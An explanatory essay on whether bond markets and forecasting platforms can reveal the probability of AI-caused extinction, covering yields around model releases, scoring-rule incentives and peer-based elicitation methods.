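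A doubter also cannot use the yield to support a figure like Grilo's. In the table, the yields for one in ten million and one in a thousand differ by only 0.1 points. Yardeni (2026) reports in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that the ordinary ten-year yield, which includes expected inflation, fell by almost that much, 0.09 points, on 15 October alone.

Yields fell that day because investors were worried about AI and growth. Someone who fears a recession, or even a survivable catastrophe, may want more safe bonds, which lowers yields, but someone who fears extinction has no use for them. If investors feared both, the effects could partly cancel out and leave yields little changed.

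### Bond yields when new models come out

The level of interest rates has too many causes to reveal much about AI, so economists have also looked at how rates change when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign that extinction or explosive growth was closer.

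To check whether this was luck, they picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. After allowing for the number of bonds they had examined, the result had a p-value of 0.039 over 15 trading days either side of a release, meaning that random dates would produce a result at least as extreme about 4% of the time. Over 30 days it was 0.132, which is not statistically significant. They also divided the releases by how predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, changed afterwards. Metaculus users expected general AI sooner after 17 releases and later after the other 13. Yields showed a statistically significant fall only for the first group.

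In a simple model, the average release would mean that investors had lowered either their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points or their yearly probability of an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome could be extinction, or a world so rich that nobody needs investments. An earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), calls these "doom" and "bliss" and shows that we can't tell them apart from bond prices, because a bond is useless to its owner in both.

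Andrews and Farboodi tested whether changes in the probability of extinction could fully explain the changes in bond prices. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. Ordinary long-term bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors had also lowered their inflation forecasts.

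Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives another reason for doubt. He calculates that the earlier estimates, added up over the releases of 2023 and 2024, imply that the yearly probability of doom or bliss fell by three percentage points. The probability would have had to start at 3% or more, which should have added at least three percentage points to interest rates. But the ten-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

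Björkegren also added models that anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed releases and rose by about the same around the 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may think open models spread profits differently, or the dates may have coincided with other news. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields fall because faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, in which case a fall could reflect good news about AI. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt.

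### How much a doubter may infer

A few investors who fear extinction can't move bond prices much. The US government bond market is worth $32 trillion. If the holders of $32 billion of it put the yearly chance of extinction at 10% and everyone else put it at zero, the average estimate, weighted by money, would be 0.01%, which would add about 0.01 percentage points to yields.

In most markets, a small group that knows better can borrow, bet heavily and move the price. Betting that extinction risk will raise interest rates could also pay very well. If the real yield on a ten-year bond that pays everything at maturity rose from 2.9% to 12.9%, the bond's price would fall by 60%. But the group would collect only if other investors became frightened while there was still time to spend the money. If the group expects them to stay calm until extinction, it has no reason to make the trade, and the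 price can stay wrong.

According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Their shareholders have a strong financial reason to forecast those profits well but almost none to forecast extinction well, and many may never have tried to forecast it.

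Calm prices should therefore lower a reader's estimate only slightly. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If investors are good at spotting such dangers, she might expect calm prices in 30% of the cases where extinction is coming and 95% of the cases where it isn't, and her estimate would fall to about 3%. If investors usually miss such dangers, she might expect calm prices in 90% and 95% of those cases, and her estimate would fall only to 9.5%. Calm prices could lower her estimate to one in a million, Grilo's figure for a decade, only if they were more than 100,000 times as likely when extinction isn't coming as when it is. Investors would need an almost perfect record of noticing disasters in advance, but in February 2020 they missed a pandemic that was already in the news.

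## Why ordinary scoring rewards a forecast of zero

Market prices reveal a probability of extinction only indirectly, but forecasting websites collect people's probabilities directly and grade them with a scoring rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score. When the question is whether it will rain, these rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, because they get a grade whether or not it rains. Nobody gets a grade after extinction, so a forecast of zero earns the best score regardless of what the forecaster believes.

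### The best report when outcomes count unequally

Suppose Carl believes an event has probability p, and he reports G. His score counts with weight w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, his expected penalty is

w₁ × p × (1 − G)² + w₀ × (1 − p) × G²

Raising G makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, which is where

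w₁ × p × (1 − G) = w₀ × (1 − p) × G

Solving this for G gives his best report:

G = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

Under the logarithmic score, his expected penalty is −w₁p ln G − w₀(1 − p) ln(1 − G). This is lowest where w₁p / G = w₀(1 − p) / (1 − G), which is the same condition, so the best report is the same. If the weights are equal, Carl's best report is his honest probability, p. Otherwise, he minimizes his expected penalty by multiplying his honest odds by w₁/w₀. Lerch and colleagues present a general version of this result, by the statisticians Gneiting and Ranjan, for forecasts that cover a whole range of outcomes. A forecaster finds the best forecast by multiplying each outcome's probability by its weight, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

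If the event is extinction, w₁ is zero, so Carl's best report is also zero, however likely he thinks extinction is. Suppose he thinks the probability is 90%. If he reports 90%, his Brier penalty is 0.81 if humanity survives and zero if it doesn't, so his expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. If he reports 0%, his expected penalty is zero. The logarithmic score normally deters people from reporting 0% by imposing an infinite penalty if the event happens, but after extinction nobody would be alive to impose it.

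This derivation assumes that Carl cares only about his average score. According to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a rule that rewards honesty from such a forecaster may not reward it from one who dislikes risk. That could change the other figures below, but not the result for extinction. A report of 0% gets a perfect score in every future where someone is left to score it, so forecasters should choose it whatever their attitude to risk.

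The temptation to say 0% is much stronger for people who are very worried. By saying 0%, Carl avoids an expected penalty of 0.081 if he believes the risk is 90%, 0.009 if he believes it is 10%, and 0.0001 if he believes it is 1%. A doubter like Dora therefore loses almost nothing by reporting her real estimate.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Many questions about AI cover more than extinction. Suppose a website asks whether AI will kill at least a billion people by the end of 2035, and Carl believes there is a 10% chance. He thinks that half of this probability is extinction and half is a catastrophe with survivors. If the event happens, there is only a 50% chance that anyone will be around to score him, so w₁ is 0.5 and his best report is

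0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 5.3%

This is his probability of the disaster given that somebody survives to grade the forecast.

Now suppose that Carl expects any such disaster to leave survivors. They would pay five times as much attention to his forecast, whether to praise or blame him, as people would after a quiet decade. With w₁ at 5, his best report is

5 × 0.1 / (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 36%

A forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 10% might therefore report 0%, 5% or 36%, depending on who survives and what they pay attention to.

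| Honest belief | All extinction (w₁ = 0) | Half extinction (w₁ = 0.5) | Survivors pay five times the attention (w₁ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 0% | 5.3% | 36% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 83% |
| 90% | 0% | 82% | 98% |

The two distortions can cancel out. If one in five of these disasters left survivors and those survivors were five times as attentive, w₁ would be 1 and Carl should report his honest 10%. But an organiser couldn't rely on this, because nobody knows either number.

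A reader who knew the weights could work backwards from the report to the belief. For example, a report of 36% with a weight of five implies a belief of 10%. She can't do this for extinction, because Carl would report the same number whatever he believed.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues call the problem of extra attention after a disaster the *forecaster's dilemma*. In the extreme case, people look at forecasts only after a disaster. Then w₀ is zero and the best report is 100%. In their words, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Their simulated "extremist", who added a large fixed amount to every forecast, benefited from this.

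They found the same problem when the imaginary forecasters gave full sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. Under the logarithmic score, the extremist's average penalty over all outcomes was 5.90, against 1.22 for the well-informed forecaster. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's penalty was lower, at 1.88 against 2.30. When outcomes were easy to predict, the well-informed forecaster had the lower penalty even on the extreme cases, but few people would say AI disasters are easy to predict.

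Some scoring rules emphasise extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. One that Lerch and colleagues tested scores the details of a forecast only when the outcome is extreme. When the outcome is ordinary, it still penalises the forecaster for the total probability they gave to extremes. The well-informed forecaster scored 0.164 on this rule and the extremist 2.205, where lower is better. The rule could suit a question about how many people AI accidents will kill next year. For a yes-or-no question, it is the same as the ordinary logarithmic score.

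A journalist can avoid the dilemma without a special formula by grouping forecasts by the probability given rather than by the outcome. For example, she could find every year in which Carl gave a 30% chance of a serious AI accident and count how many had one.

### Impatient forecasters and early events

The timing of a score can also change how much it matters to a forecaster. Many questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. These can resolve "yes" at any time before the deadline, but can resolve "no" only once it arrives. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this difference rewards impatient people for exaggerating.

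Their example is a best-of-three match in which Alice leads Bob by one game to nil. If the players are evenly matched, Alice has a 75% chance of winning the series, and only she can win it in the second game. A forecaster who values points after the second game 10% more than points after the third does best by reporting 76.2%. If the question is whether Bob will win, she does best by reporting 23.8% instead of an honest 25%, because the series ends early only if Bob loses.

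The effect is larger over longer periods. Suppose Carl sees a 10% chance of a survivable AI catastrophe within ten years, with each year equally likely. The website will score him at the end of the year in which the catastrophe happens, or after ten years if it doesn't. If he values points 10% more for each year sooner he gets them, a "yes" counts on average for about 1.59 times as much as a "no", so his best report is about 15%.

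Hoga and Lehmann also analyse questions about when something will happen. Suppose a forecaster is sure that an event will happen within ten years and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely. At a continuous discount rate of 10% a year, she should report a 62% chance that it happens in the first five years, although she believes the chance is 50%. An infinitely impatient forecaster would put all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

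### The test on Metaculus

To see whether people do this, Hoga and Lehmann examined forecasts from Metaculus. They sorted its yes-or-no questions by hand and found 775 with a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 had an open date and could resolve early only if the answer was "yes", such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Russia and Crimea before 2024. They compared the forecasts of 202 people who had each made at least 80 forecasts of both kinds.

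When these people gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions, so those forecasts were nearly calibrated. On open-date questions, it happened only 17.1% of the time, so those forecasts were clearly too high.

The fixed-date and open-date questions covered different subjects, which could have caused the gap. Elections accounted for 25% of the fixed-date forecasts but only 3% of the open-date ones. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts to balance 80 topics and tags. They also compared each person's open-date forecasts with the same person's fixed-date forecasts, in case different people preferred different questions. The gap remained in both checks, and also when they used only each person's first or last forecast on a question. In their fitted model, an event that happens 30% of the time gets an average forecast of 32.9% on fixed-date questions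 and 36.4% on open-date ones.

Another explanation is that people expect change too soon. Hoga and Lehmann tested this with 197 questions that could resolve early only if the answer was "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. This expectation should make forecasts on such questions too low, and on average they were lower than forecasts on fixed-date questions. But the pattern was less clear, and most of the questions were about sports and other competitions.

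The gap may also be too large for impatience alone to explain. To turn a belief of 17.1% into the same report as a belief of 23.2%, an early "yes" would have to count for about 1.46 times as much as a late "no". The average forecast looked 227 days ahead. Even if every "yes" came 227 days sooner than a "no", a forecaster would have to discount the future at a rate of about 85% a year. People don't discount money that steeply when they take out a mortgage, though they may well lose interest in website points that quickly. Impatience probably explains part of the gap, and ordinary misjudgment the rest.

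### Four remedies

Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. One is to increase later rewards to make up for impatience, but the organiser would have to know how impatient each forecaster is. Another is to ask about fixed dates and give out no points until those dates arrive. Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best choice for most purposes because it is simple, although a few fixed dates give less information than a full forecast of the timing. It also can't prevent earlier rewards from other sources, such as newspaper praise the day after a disaster.

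Getting rid of rewards would remove the reason to exaggerate, but also a reason to be careful, and reputations would still matter. A reader could instead correct the forecasts afterwards, if she knew how much each person had distorted them. Hoga and Lehmann conclude that every remedy has drawbacks, and that it is inherently hard to reward honest forecasts of events that can happen at any time.

The bias they found comes from impatience and raises forecasts of disasters that people will survive, whereas the absence of survivors lowers forecasts of extinction. Both effects would apply to Carl's question about a billion deaths, where half the probability is extinction. The weight would be 0.5 × 1.59, or about 0.8, and his best report would be about 8%, not far from his honest 10%. With different assumptions, his best report could easily have been above 10%.

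Most of these remedies fail for extinction. Larger rewards don't help because forecasters could never collect them if extinction happened. A fixed date doesn't help if nobody is alive on that date. Readers can't correct a forecast of 0% because a forecaster could give it whatever they believed. If the organiser removes the rewards, forecasters no longer have an incentive to say 0%, but their only reason to think hard is that they want to get the answer right.

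### Points, rankings and prizes

Websites can also create unequal weights by accident. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found an example on the website Good Judgment Open, which averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question stayed open. They imagined an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, on a question that otherwise stays open for a year. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. For the first two weeks, the best report is

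0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

This is the same formula as before, with w₀ at 2/52. Sempere and Lawsen also describe someone who sees a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question. They say she should report 99.86%. This seems to be a slip, because the formula gives 88%, which is still far above the 1% she believes.

Good Judgment said it already knew about the problem. It had raised the problem during an earlier forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, but other participants had voted against changing the rule. Metaculus avoids the problem by giving everyone a score of zero for each day between an early answer and the planned closing date. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that without those zeros, people could game a question such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. They would forecast nearly 100% at first, when the question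 could only resolve "yes", and lower their forecasts later. The zeros don't remove the effect of impatience, because forecasters still get their points sooner if the answer is "yes".

Rankings by average score also reward people for choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question where the chance is between 10% and 90% to protect her average, even if she knows the exact chance. A forecaster with an average of 0.20 over ten questions could answer ten more about extinction with 0%, and her average over all twenty would be 0.10 for as long as humanity survives. If Carl started with the same average and gave an honest 90% on the ten extra questions, his would rise to about 0.51.

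Prizes for the top few places reward risk-taking. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions, in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest, 16.2% if she distorted one forecast and 17.3% if she distorted two. With about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

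Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a long tournament doesn't always make forecasters honest. Suppose one forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say about 50% every time. With 32 or more events, she is more likely to win if she says 30% and 70% than if she stays close to the truth. Her score is worse on average but varies less, so she is less likely to lose her lead through bad luck. Rivals who are behind have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues find that two forecasters will be roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's forecasts well.

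Witkowski and colleagues prove that honest forecasting cannot be strictly the best strategy in a contest where the forecasts and outcomes alone decide the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a forecast make no difference to who wins. They suggest a lottery in which a better score brings a better chance of the prize. This works for ordinary events but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to hold the draw.

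Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score relative to other forecasters. Squaring still favours risk. For example, a steady forecaster who always gets 10 points earns 100 shares of the prize, while a gambler who is equally likely to get 0 or 19 averages only 9.5 points but about 180 shares. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a large number of independent questions, because good and bad luck then mostly even out. But questions about AI are often connected, since one breakthrough could settle several of them, so a tournament might need many more questions than it appears to for luck to even out. Metaculus partly corrects for this by giving closely related questions less weight.

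Contests also discourage forecasters from explaining their reasoning, because rivals can use it. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he had commented less over time for this reason. This is a serious drawback in a dispute about extinction, where others can check little besides the reasoning.

### Do people respond when no money is at stake?

If impatience caused the gap that Hoga and Lehmann found, it suggests that people respond even to points and reputation, which are all that most Metaculus forecasts earn. At least one forecaster has said so openly. A 2021 question on the website CSET-Foretell was whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A forecaster in the site's top 1% commented that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take five years and "I wouldn't care about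 my Foretell predictions then".

Few people are likely to be so calculating. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters distort their answers deliberately, but a bad scoring rule can have the same effect without anyone intending it. People may treat their scores as feedback and learn the wrong lesson, or those who happen to exaggerate may rise to the top of the rankings. But Hoga and Lehmann cite research showing that people strongly prefer to be honest and to seem honest, which may limit how much they distort their answers.

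Evidence about extinction forecasts is harder to interpret. Some Metaculus users have joked about forecasting low on these questions because they won't get a score if everyone is dead. In October 2025, the community forecast on jzima's (2017) question about human extinction by 2100 was 1%. Metaculus accepts forecasts as low as 0.1%, so most of these people had not gone as low as they could. But they had little reason to, because on Metaculus's scale, where a perfect forecast gets 100 points, moving from 10% to 1% gains about 14 points if humanity survives, while moving from 1% to 0.1% gains only about one more. Most of them will also be dead by 2100 whatever happens, so even a slight wish to be accurate should matter more to them than the points. That last argument is much weaker for a question that closes in 2030.

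The same formula covers a forecaster who wants to be right for its own sake. Suppose a tenth of what she cares about is being right, even if nobody ever finds out, and the rest is points. Then w₁ is 0.1 instead of zero. If she reports 1%, she actually believes about 9%, while a completely honest forecaster who reports 1% believes 1%. We can't tell from the Metaculus forecast which of these forecasters is more typical.

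An organiser could find out by running an experiment on ordinary events. She could write 50 questions about strikes, storms and elections in the next three months and randomly divide several hundred forecasters into two groups. She would score one group normally and tell the other that she will cancel any question where the answer is "yes" and give no points for it, so that a forecast of 0% always scores best, as it does for extinction. If the first group's forecasts averaged 30% and the second group's averaged 15%, the second group would be acting roughly as if w₁ were 0.4. If they treated extinction the same way, a forecast of 1% would correspond to a belief of about 2.4%. She could repeat the experiment with a cash prize to see how much difference money makes. The correction would still be rough, since people who have argued about AI for years may care more about being right on extinction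 than on next month's storms.

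## Scoring forecasters against one another

Nobody can grade a forecast of extinction against the outcome, but an organiser can grade it against other people's forecasts, which is called *peer-based scoring*. Forecasters get their grades and prizes within days or weeks, so they can spend the money even if extinction comes later, and a forecast of 0% no longer automatically gets the best score. But forecasters may report what they expect others to say instead of what they believe. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for methods that reward honesty most.

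### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, pay forecasters for predicting another skilled group:

1. Recruit people who forecast well in earlier tournaments.
2. Divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
3. Let each team discuss the question, then collect a forecast from every member.
4. Pay each member according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

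Suppose the prize is $100, minus $1 for each squared percentage point of distance, and the other team's median is 4%. If Dora says 3%, she gets $99. If Carl says 10%, he gets $64.

The method relies on careful people expecting other careful people to get close to the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains this with a Schelling point, an answer people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is a Schelling point.

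Scoring forecasters against one another can produce more than one stable answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable if all three give it, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it arrives at 500 million, they should do it too. The second condition is hard to meet for AI extinction, because people have worked on the question for years and still disagree.

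### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a method that rewards answers for being more common than people predicted. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question, then predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is geometric. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

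Suppose an organiser asks a thousand experts whether the risk of AI extinction this century is above 5%. The experts all start out thinking the danger is equally likely to be real or slight. They also know that 60% of them will come across worrying evidence if it is real, and 20% if it is slight. Those who find such evidence will believe "yes" and the rest "no". Carl has found some, so he now thinks there is a 75% chance that the danger is real and expects 50% of the experts to say yes. Dora has found none, so she puts the chance at one third and expects 33% to say yes.

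| Answer | Score if the danger is real | Score if it is slight | Carl's expected score | Dora's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Carl and Dora each do best by saying what they believe, which is yes for Carl and no for Dora. Carl treats his own worry as a sign that other people are worried. Dora lacks that sign, so he expects people like her to underestimate how many will say yes.

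Scoring forecasters against one another works only if they share the same starting beliefs, draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and expect the others to answer honestly. Prelec's version also needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, so an organiser who wanted probabilities would have to offer ranges such as 0–1% and 1–10%.

A long public argument can also remove the surprise that the score depends on. If everyone already knows that 10% of the experts will say yes, everyone predicts 10%, and the score for "yes" is ln(0.1 / 0.1), or zero. The score for "no" is zero too, so Carl and Dora gain nothing by being honest.

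### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use later traders in the same market instead of a second team:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts and reports a new probability.
2. After every report, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing.
3. When it closes, the last forecast stands in for the truth, and earlier traders gain or lose depending on whether they improved on the forecast before theirs.
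4. The last few traders get a flat fee instead.

If the forecast was p before a trader arrived, she changed it to q, and the last forecast is r, her payment is proportional to

r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose the forecast stands at 5%, Carl raises it to 20%, and the organiser multiplies the formula by $1,000. Carl gains $140 if the final forecast is 20% and loses $156 if it is 1%.

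The flat fee exists because a trader could otherwise profit by misleading the next one. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50% and a trader's evidence points to 49%. The next trader knows almost nothing and will believe her report. If she reports 49%, he will report about 49% too, and her penalty for the remaining uncertainty is 0.693. If she pretends to have strong evidence and reports 99%, he will report about 99%, and her penalty is only 0.055.

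A trader no longer profits from lying if there are enough independent traders between her and the last forecast. If the organiser wants ten traders in between and about 40 others to be paid by the formula, the market should close with probability 1 / (40 + 10), or 2%, after each report. Each trader then has an 18% chance of being among the last ten and getting the flat fee.

Under these conditions, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each trader's best strategy as long as the others are honest. Traders could still agree to repeat one number, but then all except the first would earn nothing from the formula. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams whose members all said 0% would get the full prize.

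The proof assumes that traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and know this about each other. Each trader must have some useful evidence, but none can have an overwhelming amount, and different evidence must lead to different forecasts. Traders must also share a *common prior*, meaning they start with the same probability and agree on what each piece of evidence would show. Finally, their evidence must be independent given the truth. If you knew whether AI will cause extinction, learning what Carl had seen would not help you guess what Dora had seen.

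### Different starting points and shared reading

The dispute over extinction violates the last two assumptions badly. Suppose Carl starts at 10% and Dora at one in a million, and both read a report that is twice as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. Carl moves to 18% and Dora to two in a million. If Carl assumes that Dora also started at 10%, he will conclude from her forecast that she has seen evidence about 56,000 times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, when she has in fact seen the same report he has.

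Shared sources cause a different mistake, even when every trader is honest. Suppose ten traders start at a 1% chance of extinction and all read the same essay, which gives them good reason to double the odds. The right forecast is then about 2%. If each trader treats the others' forecasts as independent evidence, the odds double ten times and the market ends at 91%. If the essay had instead given them good reason to halve the odds, the right forecast would have been 0.5% and the market would have ended at about one in 100,000. Traders could correct for this if they knew how much of their reading overlapped, but people who have followed the same argument for years may not know which essay convinced them.

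### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, new Covid-19 cases in India and the temperature in Central Park. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. They told 423 people that the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100, and 428 that the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A lottery decided who won among the other 433.

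The table shows each group's median error on a scale where the lottery group's mean is zero and lower is better.

| Group | Error in the central forecast | Error in the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Ordinary scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the lottery. It did as well as ordinary scoring on the central forecasts, but slightly worse when Karger and colleagues also counted the ranges people gave (p = 0.03).

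The result is encouraging for ordinary events, but the test was easy. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 methods, that the participants were predicting a separate panel of experts rather than another group like themselves. They may have assumed that the panel would be very close to the truth, which would have given them a good reason to look for the truth too. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. On extinction, the panel would have no outcome to be scored against either.

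In their second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams could not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both predicted the fewest deaths under a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order.

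The two skilled teams agreed, but both were far too optimistic. In August 2020, the median forecast for pandemic deaths that year was about 280,000, and the real figure was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. These errors don't show that reciprocal scoring was at fault, because the pandemic also surprised many forecasters who weren't scored this way.

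There is less evidence for the other methods. According to Lehmann, most tests of the Bayesian truth serum told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. This seems to make answers more honest. In one experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real but claimed they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Among those told that honesty would earn them the most, the hypothetical figure was 47%. But an organiser could make the same announcement and pay people by any formula, so the experiment provides little evidence about Prelec's formula.

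In a study that used the serum for long-term energy forecasts, experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11–25%, or by more than 51%, would have received high scores, while those who expected a rise of 26–50% would have received a negative score. It is hard to see how the middle forecast could be worse than both its neighbours, so Lehmann concludes that the method's assumptions had probably failed.

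Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market on people. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij tested a simpler version, in which traders with play money guessed the share of black balls in an urn, and found it as accurate as an ordinary market. However, many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference between the two markets. In a similar experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

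Peer-based scoring can also make people less honest. Lehmann describes an experiment with an older method in which participants played many rounds of a simple game. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than the truth, while people on a flat fee mostly told the truth. The game favoured the flat fee because telling the truth took no effort. Forecasting does take effort, so a prize may be worth offering. A recent study of low-probability events found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. But Lehmann concludes that nobody can yet recommend these methods for use in science, policy or business, mainly because the evidence is weak and most participants can't understand the rules.

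### Guessing the consensus

Suppose Carl believes the risk of extinction is 20% but expects the reference group's median to be 1%. Under the prize rule above, with $400 at stake instead of $100, he expects to get $39 if he answers honestly and $400 if he says 1%.

He may also care about being right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the best report for someone with both motives:

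report = (α × own belief + π × expected group forecast) / (α + π)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is how much the prize matters. The table applies this to Carl and to Dora, who believes the risk is one in a million and also expects the group to say 1%.

| Share of weight on the truth | Carl reports | Dora reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
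| 10% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 1% | 1% |

Their beliefs differ by a factor of 200,000, but if a tenth of the weight is on the truth, their reports differ by a factor of only about three, and a reader might think they had nearly settled the dispute. Dora has a much weaker financial incentive to misreport than Carl, since an honest answer would cost her only about $1. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend logarithmic scores for rare disasters, but those scores would give Dora a stronger reason to move her report towards 1%.

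The designers reply that Carl shouldn't expect such a gap. In their model, forecasters start with no opinion and each receives independent, unbiased evidence. If Carl's evidence points to 20%, 20% is also his best guess at what the others will say, and the two parts of the formula agree. To get closer to this in practice, they recruit superforecasters who have good records on many subjects and whose views on the question nobody knows. They also use large teams, so that Carl won't leave out an obscure article for fear that the others haven't seen it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

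This is a good answer for a new question about Covid-19 policy. In an anonymous survey after that study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, but by only about 15% on average. Carl would have to shade his forecast by 95% to get from 20% to 1%.

The reply is much weaker for extinction. Forecasters have published their probabilities, and Carl can look up what people like those on the panel usually say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves warn that the logic fails if forecasters can rely on stereotypes of the other team's views. The calculation about the obscure article doesn't help much. One reader would have to persuade enough teammates to move the median, and Carl may have no secret evidence, because he and the panel may have read the same arguments and disagreed about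 them.

A doubter could fairly ask why Carl still believes 20% if he expects a panel of excellent forecasters to say 1%. If he thinks they are better judges of this question, he should lower his estimate, and a lower report would then be honest. But he might think that a good record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Peer-based scoring can't settle whether he is right about that, because it uses the panel's judgment as the standard.

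For ordinary events, an organiser can at least measure how strongly forecasters are tempted to guess the consensus instead of reporting their own beliefs. Lehmann suggests offering people a fair bet on the outcome after they have given a peer-scored forecast. If someone reports a 5% chance of a strike next month but then accepts a bet that is worth its price only if the chance is above 15%, the report was probably a guess at the consensus.

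### Which method to use

If somebody will be able to check the answer and pay the winners, an ordinary scoring rule is better than any of these methods. An organiser who will grade only one forecast in ten, chosen at random, still gives people a reason to be honest, because a forecast is as likely to be graded if the answer is "yes" as if it is "no". Random grading doesn't help with extinction, because forecasts can be graded only if the answer is "no".

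Reciprocal scoring suits questions whose answers nobody can ever check and on which the panel has no well-known position. For example, two teams could estimate how many deaths from AI accidents a compulsory safety test would prevent. Reciprocal scoring could also test whether each side understands the other. Karger and colleagues describe a related proposal for disputes about China, in which forecasters try to predict what each of four schools of thought will say. Carl could compete to predict the median of 20 doubters, and Dora the median of 20 concerned forecasters. If Carl said 3% and the doubters' median was 0.01%, he would learn that his opponents' estimates were far lower than he had thought, though neither number would measure the risk itself.

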